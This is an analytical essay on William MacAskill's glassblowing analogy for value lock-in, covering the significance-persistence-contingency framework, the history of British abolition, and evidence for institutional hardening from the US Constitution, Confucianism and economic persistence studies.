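# MacAskill's glassblowing analogy: are values easy to shape early and hard to change later?

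## What the analogy claims

The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill is a leading figure in effective altruism, the research field and social movement that looks for the best ways to help others. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues for longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is "a key moral priority of our time", as he told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit he co-founded, in an interview. By the long term he means up to millions of years. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) lays out the three premises of his case: future people count, there could be lots of them, and people today can make their lives go better.

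MacAskill compares history to molten glass to support the last of these premises. Many people accept that future generations matter but doubt that anything they do now could affect people so far in the future.

*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser, 2022) opens by quoting the comparison from page 6 of MacAskill's book. "At present, society is still malleable and can be blown into many shapes," MacAskill writes. The glass may later cool and harden. Depending on what happens while it is hot, it could end up "beautiful or deformed", or it "could shatter altogether". On page 43 he calls this pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity", meaning that a society's values or institutions can take many different forms during an early period and are hard to change later.

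Summaries of the book tend to leave out the shattering. In Plant's, civilisation will soon "set", and in Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (2022), the glass hardens, but neither mentions breakage. Shattering is a different kind of loss from deformation. In the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill distinguishes "trajectory changes", which alter the average value of civilisation over time, from "civilisational safeguarding", which extends its life span. A deformed vessel represents a bad trajectory, in which civilisation continues with bad values, while a shattered one most naturally represents the end of civilisation or a collapse without recovery. The hot phase is therefore dangerous as well as promising, and prolonging it may prolong the danger.

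### Three claims in one picture

Eric Schliesser, a philosopher who worked through the book in a series of posts on the blog Crooked Timber, finds three claims in this strand of MacAskill's argument and calls all of them contentious. They are that society is relatively plastic at present, that people can shape its future values, and that history shows a general movement from plasticity to rigidity. (MacAskill also calls the rigidity "lock-in". The kind that worries him most is value lock-in, an event after which the values of those in power stay within a much narrower range for a very long time.)

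None of the three claims follows from the others. A society can be plastic without anybody being able to shape it on purpose. MacAskill's later essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins and then settles on a single slot. The ball could land in any slot, but the gambler can't choose which. A society can also be easy to shape and never harden, just as fashions in dress do not. And a new technology could produce rigidity even without a historical pattern of it. MacAskill argues for rigidity both from old cases, such as Confucianism and the US Constitution, and from the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the mental work people do. These arguments are separate, so a reader could reject the historical one and still fear the technology.

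Most doubters question whether people can shape values deliberately. In Asterisk's *What We Owe The Future*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that the usual objection concerns whether anyone can "predictably affect the lives of future people in the desired direction", not whether future people matter morally. Piper thinks it can be done, though not by the routes MacAskill describes. She finds that he at times settles for an existence proof, such as the abolitionists having changed the following century, perhaps several. This shows that some past actions had long effects, but it is much less help to someone who has to choose in advance an action whose effects will be both lasting and good. By 2025 MacAskill had added predictability to his own account. He now asks for effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and that predictably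 change the expected value of the future.

Naked Capitalism's review *What We Owe the Future* (2023) challenges the same claim by criticizing the metaphor's wording. The reviewer accepts that history is plastic and depends on human action, but objects that "malleable" implies a hammer. Nobody, including nation builders, can hammer history into shape, the reviewer argues, and hammered glass shatters. This is a little unfair as a point about words, since glassblowers work with breath. A better, related objection is that a glassblower's material has no plans of its own, while society is made up of billions of people who want to shape it in different ways.

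### From picture to formula

The metaphor gives no measure of how much any particular act matters. For that MacAskill uses a framework that he created with Aron Vallinder and that Teruji Thomas developed further. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give the formal version. It has three parts:

- Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds, at any one time, while it lasts.
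- Persistence is how long the state of affairs lasts once somebody has brought it about.
- Contingency is the share of that time in which the state of affairs would not have existed without the action in question.

MacAskill's own illustration in *What We Owe the Future* is the extinction of the glyptodonts, armoured mammals that human hunters probably wiped out around 12,000 years ago. Their absence is exceptionally persistent, since it may last until the end of the universe. He guesses that their extinction was not very contingent, because if one band of hunters had spared the last of them, another would probably have killed them later. *Jane Eyre*, by contrast, was extremely contingent, because nobody else would ever have written that precise novel if Charlotte Brontë had not.

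Long-term value is the product of the three:

long-term value = significance × persistence × contingency

Suppose a moral norm is worth 2 units of value a year and lasts for 1,000 years. If the same norm would have arisen 100 years later without its founders and ended at the same date, the founders made a difference in 100 of the 1,000 years. Contingency is then 0.1, and the value of what they did is 2 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 200. If a worthless rival norm would otherwise have become permanent, the better norm would never have arisen, so contingency is 1 and the value is 2,000. The table adds three variations on these invented numbers.

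| What would have happened otherwise | Significance (units a year) | Persistence (years) | Contingency | Long-term value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same norm, 100 years later | 2 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 200 |
| Same norm, 100 years later, but the norm lasts longer | 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 200 |
| A worthless rival sets for good | 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| A worthless rival sets for good, and the norm lasts longer | 2 | 10,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
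| A rival worth 1.9 units a year sets for good | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |

Persistence multiplied by contingency is the number of years in which the action made a difference. If the norm would have arrived a century later anyway, a tenfold increase in persistence adds nothing, because contingency falls tenfold and the founders still get credit for a century. The last row shows that when significance is low because the rival norm is nearly as good, even a permanent victory over it is worth little, in this example less than bringing a good norm forward by 100 years.

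MacAskill notes in his End Notes that when the three factors are uncertain, as they are in real cases, the expected value of their product is not the product of their expected values. Suppose the norm has an even chance of two futures. In a fluid one it lasts 100 years with contingency 0.1, for a value of 20. In a rigid one it lasts 10,000 years with contingency 0.9, for a value of 18,000. The expected value is 9,010. Averaging each factor before multiplying gives 2 × 5,050 × 0.5 = 5,050, which is 44 percent too low. MacAskill says the point will not be hugely important for his purposes. It may matter more for the glassblowing analogy, because rigidity tends to raise both persistence and contingency.

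MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder present this as a heuristic and allow that some situations call for a different framework. The product measures only how much a change would matter. Effective altruists assess separately whether anyone can bring the change about, under the headings of tractability and neglectedness.

In the formula's terms, plasticity now raises contingency, because when many outcomes are still possible, what people do can decide between them. Rigidity later raises persistence. It also leaves later actors unable to undo a good norm or replace a bad one, and the glass argument depends heavily on this. If later generations could easily install the good norm themselves, the first two rows of the table would apply, where nothing anyone does is worth more than a head start. Plant doubts that any historical example in the book, including MacAskill's main one, the abolition of slavery,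 convincingly scores well on all three factors at once.

### Why "early" is not enough

"Early plasticity, later rigidity" is not by itself a reason to act early, because glass that stays molten after someone shapes it loses that shape before it sets.

Suppose, for illustration, that each century erases half of the remaining influence earlier people had on a society's values. An attempt to shape those values one century before they harden would keep half its effect, while one made ten centuries before would keep less than a thousandth and would have to be 512 times as strong to have the same lasting effect. An attempt made after the values have hardened, like a push on cooled glass, would change little. Influence is therefore greatest late in the soft period, when values can still be changed and others have little time left to undo the change.

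The argument therefore needs a reason to think that values will set soon. MacAskill argues that the modern rate of change can continue only for thousands of years, but that limit is too loose to create much urgency. At the rate of loss just supposed, only about a millionth of today's influence would remain after 2,000 years. In practice, most of the urgency comes from the prospect of AGI.

Plant suspects special pleading, since people may always think their own time is special. He adds that MacAskill has argued against the "hinge of history" hypothesis, on which the present is a pivotal period. MacAskill replies in the End Notes that his article opposes the idea that this is the most influential time ever, and that the case for an "enormously influential" time is very strong. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't establish when values will become hard to change. MacAskill also doesn't always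 write as if the glass were about to set. In the same notes, he says that because so much remains unknown, he is more positive about building up resources to use in decades' time than about acting immediately, which is sensible only if values can still be shaped by then.

An early push can still matter if it changes which later shapes are possible. This is path-dependence, which means that a later outcome depends on which of several possible earlier events happened. Another of MacAskill's images, a ball rolling over uneven ground until it settles in a valley, fits path-dependence better than glass does. A nudge at the top of a ridge can determine which valley the ball ends up in, however long it rolls afterward.

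His 2025 essay adds a mechanism he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who can secure ten years in power use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. The point of no return may then come well before anyone has the means to hold power permanently. If MacAskill is right, the time to act is sooner than it looks, but only because the glass is in effect setting sooner, not because being near the beginning of history gives anyone influence.

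### Shaping the glass or keeping it hot

If the glass will set soon, the analogy can be read as supporting nearly opposite advice. Prospect's reviewer takes it as a call to act before the glass hardens. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, takes it as a reason to keep the glass fluid so that future generations, who will probably have more insight, can decide for themselves.

Both readings have support in the book. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes MacAskill's advice to make "as much moral progress as possible before any point of lock-in" and to "keep our options open as much as possible". MacAskill has since separated the two. The contents list of *Better Futures*, his 2025 essay series for Forethought, has one heading for "Keeping our options open", which includes explicitly temporary commitments, and another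 for "Steering our trajectory", which includes the values and rights of AI systems.

The advice to shape the glass can conflict with the advice to keep it hot. People who shape it want the result to last, but the more their values persist, the narrower the choices of later generations. People who keep it hot have to accept that good norms stay as easy to erase as bad ones. Keeping it hot is worthwhile only if the values humanity would reach with more time are enough better than those that would set now to justify the added risk of shattering. In the analogy, MacAskill's ideal of a "long reflection", a safe and stable period for working out what is good before anyone does anything irreversible, would require glass that stays soft and cannot break.

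Prospect's reviewer looks for a middle way between the two in what he calls meta-values. A society would cultivate reason, reflection and empathy and let better views win over time, rather than fix a particular political or sexual morality. This would still shape the glass because, as Stein points out, openness and flexibility are values too, and often controversial ones. He adds that future generations may regret them, although he thinks openness is the most prudent choice. MacAskill calls this difficulty the "lock-in paradox": people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

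Hanson thinks MacAskill underrates the danger that a central power strong enough to restrain competition between nations could itself freeze values. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under competition. His objection applies most strongly to proposals like international limits on a country's population, which MacAskill raises in the book. It applies less to MacAskill's recommendations of free speech and political experimentation, which need no world authority to enforce them.

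## Could values have turned out otherwise? The case of slavery

The glassblowing analogy only works if values could have turned out differently. If every society arrives at the same values whatever its members do, a reformer can make a good norm arrive sooner but can't change the eventual outcome. MacAskill thinks technology mostly works this way. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Will MacAskill* that the incentives for growth are so strong that if only one society in thousands grows, it eventually becomes the whole economy. He thinks moral change is much more contingent. Good moral arguments affect what people believe, but he calls them "a weak force, unfortunately".

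MacAskill's mechanism comes from the theory of cultural evolution, which applies mathematical models from biology to beliefs and customs. Attitudes vary, people copy them from parents and peers, and those that best suit their environment tend to spread. Picture a landscape in which height represents fitness. A population climbs whichever hill it is on and stays at the top, because every small change is a step down. If several peaks are similar in height, early accidents and choices can decide which one a society climbs. MacAskill points out in *What We Owe the Future* that peaks of equal cultural fitness can differ greatly in moral worth. One of his examples is meat eating, where he thinks the difference between India and Brazil has deep historical roots. In household surveys from the late 1990s, the share of vegetarians was 34 percent in India and 3.6 percent in Brazil.

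MacAskill adds that evolution can be contingent even with a single peak, if the climb takes long enough. With many peaks, a society may keep slavery forever, but with one peak and a slow climb, it eventually gives slavery up, and people's actions affect only when that happens. MacAskill asks whether abolition was like electricity, which was more or less inevitable once somebody had the idea, or like the necktie, which spread almost everywhere but could easily have been something else.

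### From Benjamin Lay to the 1833 Act

MacAskill estimates that enslaved people made up 10 to 20 percent of the population in many agricultural societies. Critics had attacked particular abuses, such as the Spanish enslavement of Native Americans. But Christopher Leslie Brown, the historian MacAskill relies on most, told 80,000 Hours that there were no movements to end slavery itself before the eighteenth century.

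Philadelphia's Quakers began to worry about slavery in 1688, according to The American Scholar's *A Teacher and a Friend*. One early activist was Benjamin Lay, a Quaker with dwarfism who had kept a shop in Barbados. He lashed several hungry enslaved workers who stole from it, then felt ashamed and began asking them about their lives. He later spent 27 years in Pennsylvania haranguing other Quakers about slavery, and once used a bladder of fake blood to do it.

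Many of those Quakers owned or traded slaves. Brown gives two reasons why the dissenters were still listened to. Quakers had no priesthood that could rule an opinion unorthodox. And in most of the northern colonies enslaved people were only 5 or 10 percent of the population, enough for Quakers to see slavery firsthand but too few for the whole economy to depend on it. In Barbados, where the economy did depend on slavery, Quaker dissent never succeeded. By the 1770s American Quakers had made giving up slaves a condition of membership.

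That rule bound only Quakers. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia teacher, tried to persuade everyone else with pamphlets that he sent throughout the colonies and England. When colonists claimed natural rights in their dispute with Parliament, he asked about the natural rights of the people they owned. British writers mocked slaveholders who demanded liberty, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Brown says neither side meant to free anybody, but together they turned slavery from a fact of life into something people could be guilty of, and made opposing it a mark of virtue.

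Thomas Clarkson was the first to think of a national public campaign against the British slave trade, and he devoted himself to it until 1807. Supporters petitioned Parliament and boycotted sugar, but success depended on political shifts unrelated to slavery. After Prime Minister William Pitt died in 1806, a ministry containing several opponents of the trade took office. It lasted a year, and abolishing the trade in 1807 was one of the few things its members achieved together. Slavery itself continued in the colonies until the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833. Michael Taylor, a historian of the campaign for that act, attributes its success to electoral reform, which produced a sympathetic House of Commons, together with steady pressure from antislavery societies and violent resistance by enslaved people.

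### Did slavery end because it stopped paying?

If slavery was already ending for economic reasons, these people mattered little. Eric Williams made the economic case in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that American independence weakened Britain's commitment to the West Indian sugar monopoly, that free-trade ideas spread, and that a glut of sugar in 1806 and 1807 made it feasible to end the slave trade. He granted that the abolitionists were skilful, but thought they won only because Britain's economic interests had shifted.

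MacAskill rejects this, mainly on evidence that the historian Seymour Drescher and others have assembled since the 1970s. The figures are in the end notes to What We Owe The Future. In 1805–06 British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar, and British consumption had grown by more than a third since 1787. After emancipation many freed people left the plantations and sugar exports fell. Consumers paid 48 percent more for sugar in the first four years of freedom than in the last four years of slavery, and the higher prices cost them about £21 million between 1835 and 1842. Taxpayers also paid planters £20 million in cash, or 40 percent of a year's government spending. From 1807 to 1867, Britain spent almost 2 percent of its national income a year on suppressing the slave trade.

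Some of these figures are weak evidence against Williams. High output is consistent with a glut, and owners would welcome a buyout whether their industry was failing or thriving. The rise in the price of sugar is stronger evidence. Higher duties explain part of it, but the main cause was the fall in plantation output, so Britain had given up a system that still produced cheap sugar. Brown adds that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who abandoned slavery because it was no longer profitable.

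Some historians reject only part of Williams's account. The historian Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that research in the 1970s disproved Williams's claim that the colonies were becoming unprofitable, but that the claim about free-market ideology was "more enduring". Brown thinks the crude version of Williams's account is wrong and that "the jury is still out" on how the Industrial Revolution and abolition were connected.

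*What We Owe the Past*, an article in Logos Journal, goes much further, accusing MacAskill of using Williams as a straw man to deny any link between capitalism and slavery. It also objects that he cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn as an ally against Williams, even though Blackburn called his own findings consistent with the "strong version" of Williams's thesis.

The charge about Blackburn is weaker than it sounds. MacAskill names Blackburn among the scholars who reject Williams, but he takes the list from the historian David Brion Davis, and it concerns only the cause of British abolition. Williams also argued that profits from slavery helped finance the Industrial Revolution. A historian can accept that and still deny that economics ended slavery, and Blackburn's remark comes from a book about how New World slavery developed, not how it ended. MacAskill does not deny the link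 between slavery and capitalism either. In a note, he reports the historian Adam Hochschild's view that Williams deserves credit for pointing out where the profits went.

The article is more convincing about Lay. Marcus Rediker, the biographer MacAskill follows, shows that Lay wanted abolition as part of a wider revolt against the values of the marketplace, and MacAskill leaves this out. Including it might even help MacAskill's argument, because it is harder to treat abolition as a by-product of free-market thinking if one of the first people to demand it opposed market values.

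### The case that it would have happened anyway

The historian David Eltis offers a better rival explanation than Williams does. He argues that the general spread of liberal and free-market thought in northwestern Europe made abolition very likely, because people who believed that everyone had a right not to be coerced were pushed to oppose slavery for consistency. Antislavery ideas did appear in several places, which supports his view. Condorcet and Montesquieu denounced slavery in France. Some evangelicals turned against it because planters wouldn't let them preach to the enslaved, and Brown grants that this might have led to abolition without the Quakers. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, criticizes MacAskill for ignoring influential philosophers such as Adam Smith, Joseph Priestley and James Beattie.

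MacAskill replies that ideas were not enough in France. The government abolished slavery half-heartedly in 1794, Napoleon repealed the law eight years later, and abolition became permanent only in 1848. Even the founder of the main French abolitionist society was inspired by meeting Clarkson in London. MacAskill also thinks people can live with moral inconsistency for a very long time. Brown agrees, noting that late Roman and early medieval legal thinkers regarded slavery as contrary to nature, yet for centuries nobody built a movement on the idea.

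This is a good answer to the claim that liberal ideas lead to abolition by their own logic, but a weaker one to the view that a country with newspapers, petitions and an elected parliament would eventually have found a political use for those ideas. Brown doesn't believe in long-run economic causes, but he says that if he had to look for one, it would be the spread of political power to people rich enough to take part in politics but too poor to own slaves.

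The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that societies tend to converge on liberal values because those values are closer to the moral truth, which people gradually come to recognise. Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023) also argues that history has a direction, with some mechanisms consistently pushing societies towards moral improvement. The past two centuries fit these views well, since slavery is no longer legal in any country, but the longer record fits them badly. After the Black Death, free labour replaced serfdom in Western Europe, but serfdom intensified in parts of Eastern Europe, and Western Europeans went on to build the transatlantic slave trade. Several Chinese rulers tried to reform or abolish slavery, but it revived under new dynasties until China abolished it for good in 1909. In contrast to Huemer, *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress* argues that moral progress shows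 how much people's attitudes depend on contingent social and psychological factors. Believers in convergence can reply that people are slow to recognise the moral truth. That may be so, but then their view no longer predicts when slavery would have ended.

Revolts by enslaved people are the other force that might have ended slavery without the Quakers. Schliesser objects that MacAskill credits the end of slavery to a change in morals rather than to revolts, wars or the payments that won over the planters. He doesn't recall the book mentioning the American Civil War. MacAskill's defence is that he is looking for the surprising parts of the story. Enslaved people have resisted throughout history, so their resistance can't by itself explain why a campaign succeeded in Britain in the early 1800s.

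Enslaved people resisted constantly, but not always successfully. The Haitian Revolution, which began in 1791, was the first slave revolt to win lasting freedom. MacAskill credits it in his notes, along with the Demerara rebellion of 1823 and the Jamaican rebellion of 1831, with helping the British antislavery cause. Because enslaved people resist in every slave society, they would also resist in every alternative history, which is a reason to expect slavery to fall eventually. But thousands of years of revolts had not ended slavery as an institution. The Haitian Revolution's effect was also mixed, because in France, Brown argues, it tied antislavery to turmoil and violence.

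### How much the historians claim

In *Moral Capital* (2006), Brown called the British antislavery movement "a historical accident" that might just as easily never have occurred. MacAskill reports in the end notes to *What We Owe The Future* that Brown took back the word "accident" in conversation, because abolition had many causes and was not a random event. Brown still thinks abolition was very unlikely, but he told 80,000 Hours that the unlikely part was the start of a movement. Once each generation was fighting over slavery, some law against it became "far more likely". He sees no reason why slavery could not otherwise have lasted into the early twentieth century, less than a hundred years after Britain abolished it.

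Brown also differs from MacAskill, as Wyman-McCarthy puts it, in stressing the contingency of the moment rather than that of the activists' choices. In Brown's account, the moment came from Britain's loss of its American colonies, which no abolitionist had planned. This supports the idea that history could have gone several ways more than it supports the idea that people can steer it.

Taylor makes an even narrower claim, that British emancipation could have taken decades longer than it did. Two of its most important campaigners, William Wilberforce and Zachary Macaulay, were dead by 1838, and he suggests the cause might have stalled without them. In 1824 Fowell Buxton, a leader of the campaign, would reportedly have been satisfied with abolition within seventy years.

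MacAskill's own estimate is more modest than it sounds. He imagines a hundred reruns of history and thinks it more likely than not that in between ten and ninety of them, at least 1 percent of the world's people would be enslaved when the world reached today's level of technology. The range is so wide that someone who thinks abolition was very likely could accept its lower end. The threshold is also low. MacAskill cites a figure of 40.3 million people in forced labour or forced marriage today, about 0.5 percent of the world's population, and his definition of slavery doesn't require it to be legal. A rerun with about twice today's rate, all of it illegal, could therefore count, though it would be some way from the "widespread, legally permitted slavery" that he says the modern world could have had.

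### Late or never

The estimate also leaves open whether slavery in those reruns would be permanent or would just end later. Suppose, for illustration, that from 1800 onward slavery has a one-in-ten chance of being permanently abolished each century. After two centuries, 81 of 100 reruns would still have slavery, which is well within MacAskill's range. After a thousand years 35 would, and after three thousand only 4. In this example, the date of abolition is highly contingent even though slavery eventually ends in every rerun.

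History gives much better evidence about when slavery could have been abolished than about whether it would have ended eventually. Historians can study near misses, such as the ministry that lasted a year, and judge how easily Parliament might have acted later, but they can't observe what would have happened to slavery over the following centuries had it survived. Other countries are little help, because abolition spread across the world in what MacAskill calls a single wave, so we can't know which of them would have abolished slavery alone. Brown thinks the movement was contingent mainly because it had no real precedent. That is good evidence that such movements are rare, and so that progress toward abolition is slow, but it doesn't show that values could have settled permanently on accepting slavery.

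A larger plantation lobby in Britain might have created a second peak. Brown argues that Britain would have had one, and more reason to avoid a divisive fight over slavery, if the American colonies had stayed in the empire. Such a lobby could have kept proslavery opinion alive for a long time. Slavery did survive in some places long after the great powers had turned against it, and was legal in Saudi Arabia until 1962. But it is much harder to believe that planters could have protected it for thousands of years, through every change in crops and farming methods.

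Plant therefore finds it hard to believe that abolition would never have happened. He argues that similar ideas about rights tend to occur to many people around the same time, which suggests that without the early abolitionists, slavery would have ended decades later. Even if they ended it 300 years sooner, he would consider that a magnificent achievement but "disappointingly short-term" for a book with a million-year view.

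His objection is right about abolition alone, but a delay can become permanent if values harden before it ends. If something had fixed the world's values after two centuries in the example above, slavery would have lasted in 81 of the 100 reruns, even though people in all of them would have abolished it with more time. MacAskill's argument can therefore hold even if abolition was bound to happen eventually. It requires that values harden at some point and that the values in force then could have been different. The history of abolition makes the second claim plausible.

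## Do values and institutions harden with age?

MacAskill's evidence that values harden comes mostly from history. *What We Owe the Future* has five short cases and a longer one, the rise of Confucianism. They show that some things people settle early last a very long time. For the analogy to hold, those things must also become harder to change with age, as glass does when it cools. An institution could last three centuries because it was difficult to change from the start, without ever becoming more difficult to change.

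### Five short cases

In August 1945 two American officers with a National Geographic map picked the 38th parallel as the boundary between the American and Soviet occupation zones in Korea. They could easily have picked another line. The two zones became rival states in 1948, the North invaded in 1950, and three years of war left the border close to the original line. The end notes to What We Owe the Future show how much the line came to matter. Income per person in the South rose from $1,317 in 1953 to $37,928 in 2018. In the North it was $2,462 in 1943 and $1,596 in 2018, though MacAskill warns that the Northern figures seem unreliable.

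Those numbers measure the effects of the division, not how hard it would be to undo. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, has better evidence of hardening. It finds that generational change has separated South Koreans' national pride from the idea of a single ethnic nation, which weakens the case for unification whatever the sacrifice. As people who remember one Korea die, fewer people are left who want reunification. But Germany also came out of the Second World War divided, with a heavily fortified border, and it reunited in 1990.

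The New Testament is the firmest of the five cases. Early Christians disagreed about which books were scripture, and a fourth-century Greek Bible, the Codex Sinaiticus, includes two that today's New Testament lacks. Bishops gradually converged on the present 27, and nearly all churches have kept them for some 1,600 years. But Christians who agreed on the books still disagreed about what they mean. For example, Quakers who gave up their slaves read the same New Testament as planters who kept theirs.

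The question of who would control nuclear weapons was open for a much shorter time. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed putting nuclear technology under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb in 1949, and no plan as ambitious has come close to being adopted since. It is hard to say how achievable international control ever was, because Soviet leaders had strong reasons to refuse any plan that left them without a bomb. The size of the world's stockpile kept changing after 1949, rising to about 70,000 warheads and then falling to about 12,000.

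Attitudes to climate change are the weakest case. In 1896, the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated how carbon dioxide would warm the planet. He reportedly thought the warming would be good on balance because it would give Europe milder weather. The New York Times covered the subject in 1956, but Americans' views began to harden along party lines only around the 1990s. This rigidity has lasted a few decades in one country, and people there have split into two opposed camps instead of settling on one view.

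### The Constitution's 27 amendments

The fifth case, the US Constitution, is the only one readers can easily check with numbers. Delegates wrote it in 116 days in 1787. MacAskill points out that Americans amended it eleven times in its first six years and only once in the last fifty. Both counts are right, but they leave out the 180 years in between.

| Period | Amendments ratified | Years of ratification |
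|---|---|---|
| 1789–1795 | 11 | 1791 (ten), 1795 |
| 1796–1845 | 1 | 1804 |
| 1846–1895 | 3 | 1865, 1868, 1870 |
| 1896–1945 | 6 | 1913 (two), 1919, 1920, 1933 (two) |
| 1946–1995 | 6 | 1951, 1961, 1964, 1967, 1971, 1992 |
| 1996–2026 | 0 | none |

After the first rush, amendments became more common, and they came in bursts. The Constitution could still change in 1860, although it had been amended only once in the previous 65 years. Within ten years the country had abolished slavery, made the freed people citizens and given Black men the vote. Those changes took a civil war, but the four amendments of 1913 to 1920 did not. Another amendment repealed one of those four, the prohibition of alcohol, after only 14 years.

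The first and last entries are also unusual. Ten of the eleven early amendments were a single package, the Bill of Rights, which is closer to finishing the document than to revising it. The 1992 amendment, which delays changes in congressional pay until after an election, was part of the same package when James Madison proposed it in 1789, but too few states ratified it. In 1982 Gregory Watson, a Texas undergraduate, argued in a paper that it could still be ratified, got a C, and set out to get it passed. Without that fluke, the current gap runs from 1971. It is long, at 55 years, but the gap before the Civil War amendments was 61 years.

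The rule for amending the Constitution has never become stricter. It has always required the approval of three-quarters of the states, so the text was hard to change from the beginning, and how hard it is at any given time depends on how much Americans agree. Judges have meanwhile changed the text's effect. They used one of the Civil War amendments to apply much of the Bill of Rights to state governments, which it had not originally bound. MacAskill could fairly answer that judges cannot change some parts. Most Americans would like to abolish the Electoral College, which chooses the president, and they still have it. But it is hard to abolish because of a rule adopted at the start, so it is little evidence that the Constitution hardened gradually.

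### How Confucianism won

From about the sixth century BC, as China's Zhou kings lost authority, thinkers competed to influence rival rulers. Confucians taught duty to family and superiors, Mohists wanted people to care about everyone impartially, and the thinkers later called Legalists wanted harsh laws and a strong state. Historians call this the period of the Hundred Schools of Thought, although MacAskill concedes in his end notes that the name is misleading. There were far fewer than a hundred schools, they borrowed from each other, and arguably only the Mohists and Confucians were organised as schools.

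In 221 BC Qin, a state influenced by Legalist ideas, conquered the rest of China. Its rulers burned books and executed scholars. MacAskill, following modern historians, treats the worst stories, such as the live burial of scholars and the complete eradication of Confucian influence, as exaggerations by a later court historian who had reasons to make the Qin look bad. The dynasty fell after 15 years, but even allowing for the exaggeration, an observer during its rule could reasonably have thought that Legalism had won for good.

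Confucianism did not take over at that point, although it does in popular retellings such as A Happier World's video about the book. The early courts of the next dynasty, the Han, mixed diluted Daoism and the pursuit of immortality with Legalist policies presented as Confucian. One Confucian master who insulted a Daoist classic in front of the empress dowager had to fight a boar in a pigpen. The usual account dates the Confucian victory to Emperor Wu, who reigned from 141 to 87 BC. MacAskill sides instead with the historian Liang Cai, who found that Wu employed only six Confucians in half a century, while twelve reached leading positions in the 25 years of Emperor Xuan, who came to the throne in 74 BC. Cai argues that the successful Confucians later wrote histories that made their influence seem older than it was.

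On this dating, the glass stayed soft for about four hundred years and once seemed to set in a shape that did not last. Confucianism then became the philosophy of government and public life, while Buddhism and Daoism were strong in private religion. Confucianism kept that role, with interruptions, until the empire ended in 1912. The Communists suppressed it after 1949, and it has since revived. Its content also changed, and the version that officials memorised in later centuries was a medieval reworking, partly a response to Buddhism.

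MacAskill also looks for traces of Confucianism in people's values today. In the World Values Survey, which polls people in over a hundred countries, places with a Confucian heritage, such as China and South Korea, form a distinct cluster with highly secular values. He calls this evidence "suggestive but not conclusive", because the clustering is based on only a handful of the survey's questions and some national averages change sharply from one round to the next.

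### The statistics MacAskill left out

Six cases can't establish a general pattern. Persistence studies seem to offer more systematic evidence, and an early draft of MacAskill's book relied on two of them. These studies trace present economic and social differences between places to events centuries ago. In 2008 the economist Nathan Nunn compared 52 African countries and found that those that lost more people to the slave trades are poorer today. *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) then found that members of ethnic groups that lost more people trust others less today. As the trade went on, people kidnapped and sold their neighbours and even relatives. This made mistrust sensible, and the economists suggest that it persisted after the danger had passed.

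The main objection to such studies is that neighbouring places resemble each other. Suppose someone paints two maps of a country independently, each in large smooth patches of colour, and then compares them at 250 towns. Towns in the same patch have nearly the same colour, so the comparison contains far fewer than 250 separate pieces of evidence, and a few large patches will often line up by chance. Conley and Kelly (2024) simulated this in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. An ordinary test should find a link between unrelated maps about 5 percent of the time, but it found one in 38 percent of runs. In 8 percent of runs, the link looked so strong that textbook formulas would put the odds of it arising by chance at less than one in 10,000.

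Morgan Kelly had been making this case for some years. His *Understanding Persistence* (2020) applied three simple checks for geographical trends to 25 well-known studies, and the effects typically shrank by more than half. Kelly's work and a critique by Leticia Arroyo Abad and Noel Maurer led MacAskill to commission a review from the researcher Jaime Sevilla. MacAskill then dropped the studies because he "did not feel confident enough" in them.

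Sevilla's *Persistence: A Critical Review* is more favourable to the field than that decision suggests. Sevilla reanalysed seven papers, checking whether past and present really correlate, whether a natural experiment shows that the past event caused the difference, and whether the difference shows up in the children of people who moved away, which would suggest that parents rather than surroundings pass it on. All seven gave some evidence of a lasting correlation. When he pooled the results, a change of one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference between places) in the past went with a change of 0.28 standard deviations in the present. The pooled causal effect was 0.11 standard deviations. He warns that the pooling is naive. On their own, correlations of 0.28 and 0.11 account for about 8 percent and 1 percent of the variation.

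Only two of the seven papers met Sevilla's standard for transmission through families. One was the paper on mistrust, and the other, which he thought the cleanest case of persistence, links long exposure to the medieval Western Church with individualism today. Nunn's causal result on income disappeared once Sevilla accounted for how prosperous regions were before colonisation. Kelly had shown that the mistrust result depends on respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria. In an informal follow-up, *Can we influence the values of our descendants*, Sevilla decided that this mattered less than he had thought, because those respondents are about a quarter of the sample, too many to dismiss as outliers.

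The later retest by Conley and Kelly is much harsher. They retested a leading result from each of 30 studies, adding a smooth surface to control for broad geographical trends. They also grouped the places into a few large blocks, usually four, so that similarities between neighbours would not be counted as independent evidence. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5 percent level. With an extra control added, the probability of seeing a link this strong by chance rose from under 0.1 percent to 58 percent for the mistrust paper, and from 0.3 to 24 percent for Nunn's paper on income. For the Church study that Sevilla rated highest, it was 28 percent.

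This doesn't prove that the past has no effect. With only four blocks, an effect has to be very large to pass the test, so a real but modest one would often fail. Conley and Kelly write that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

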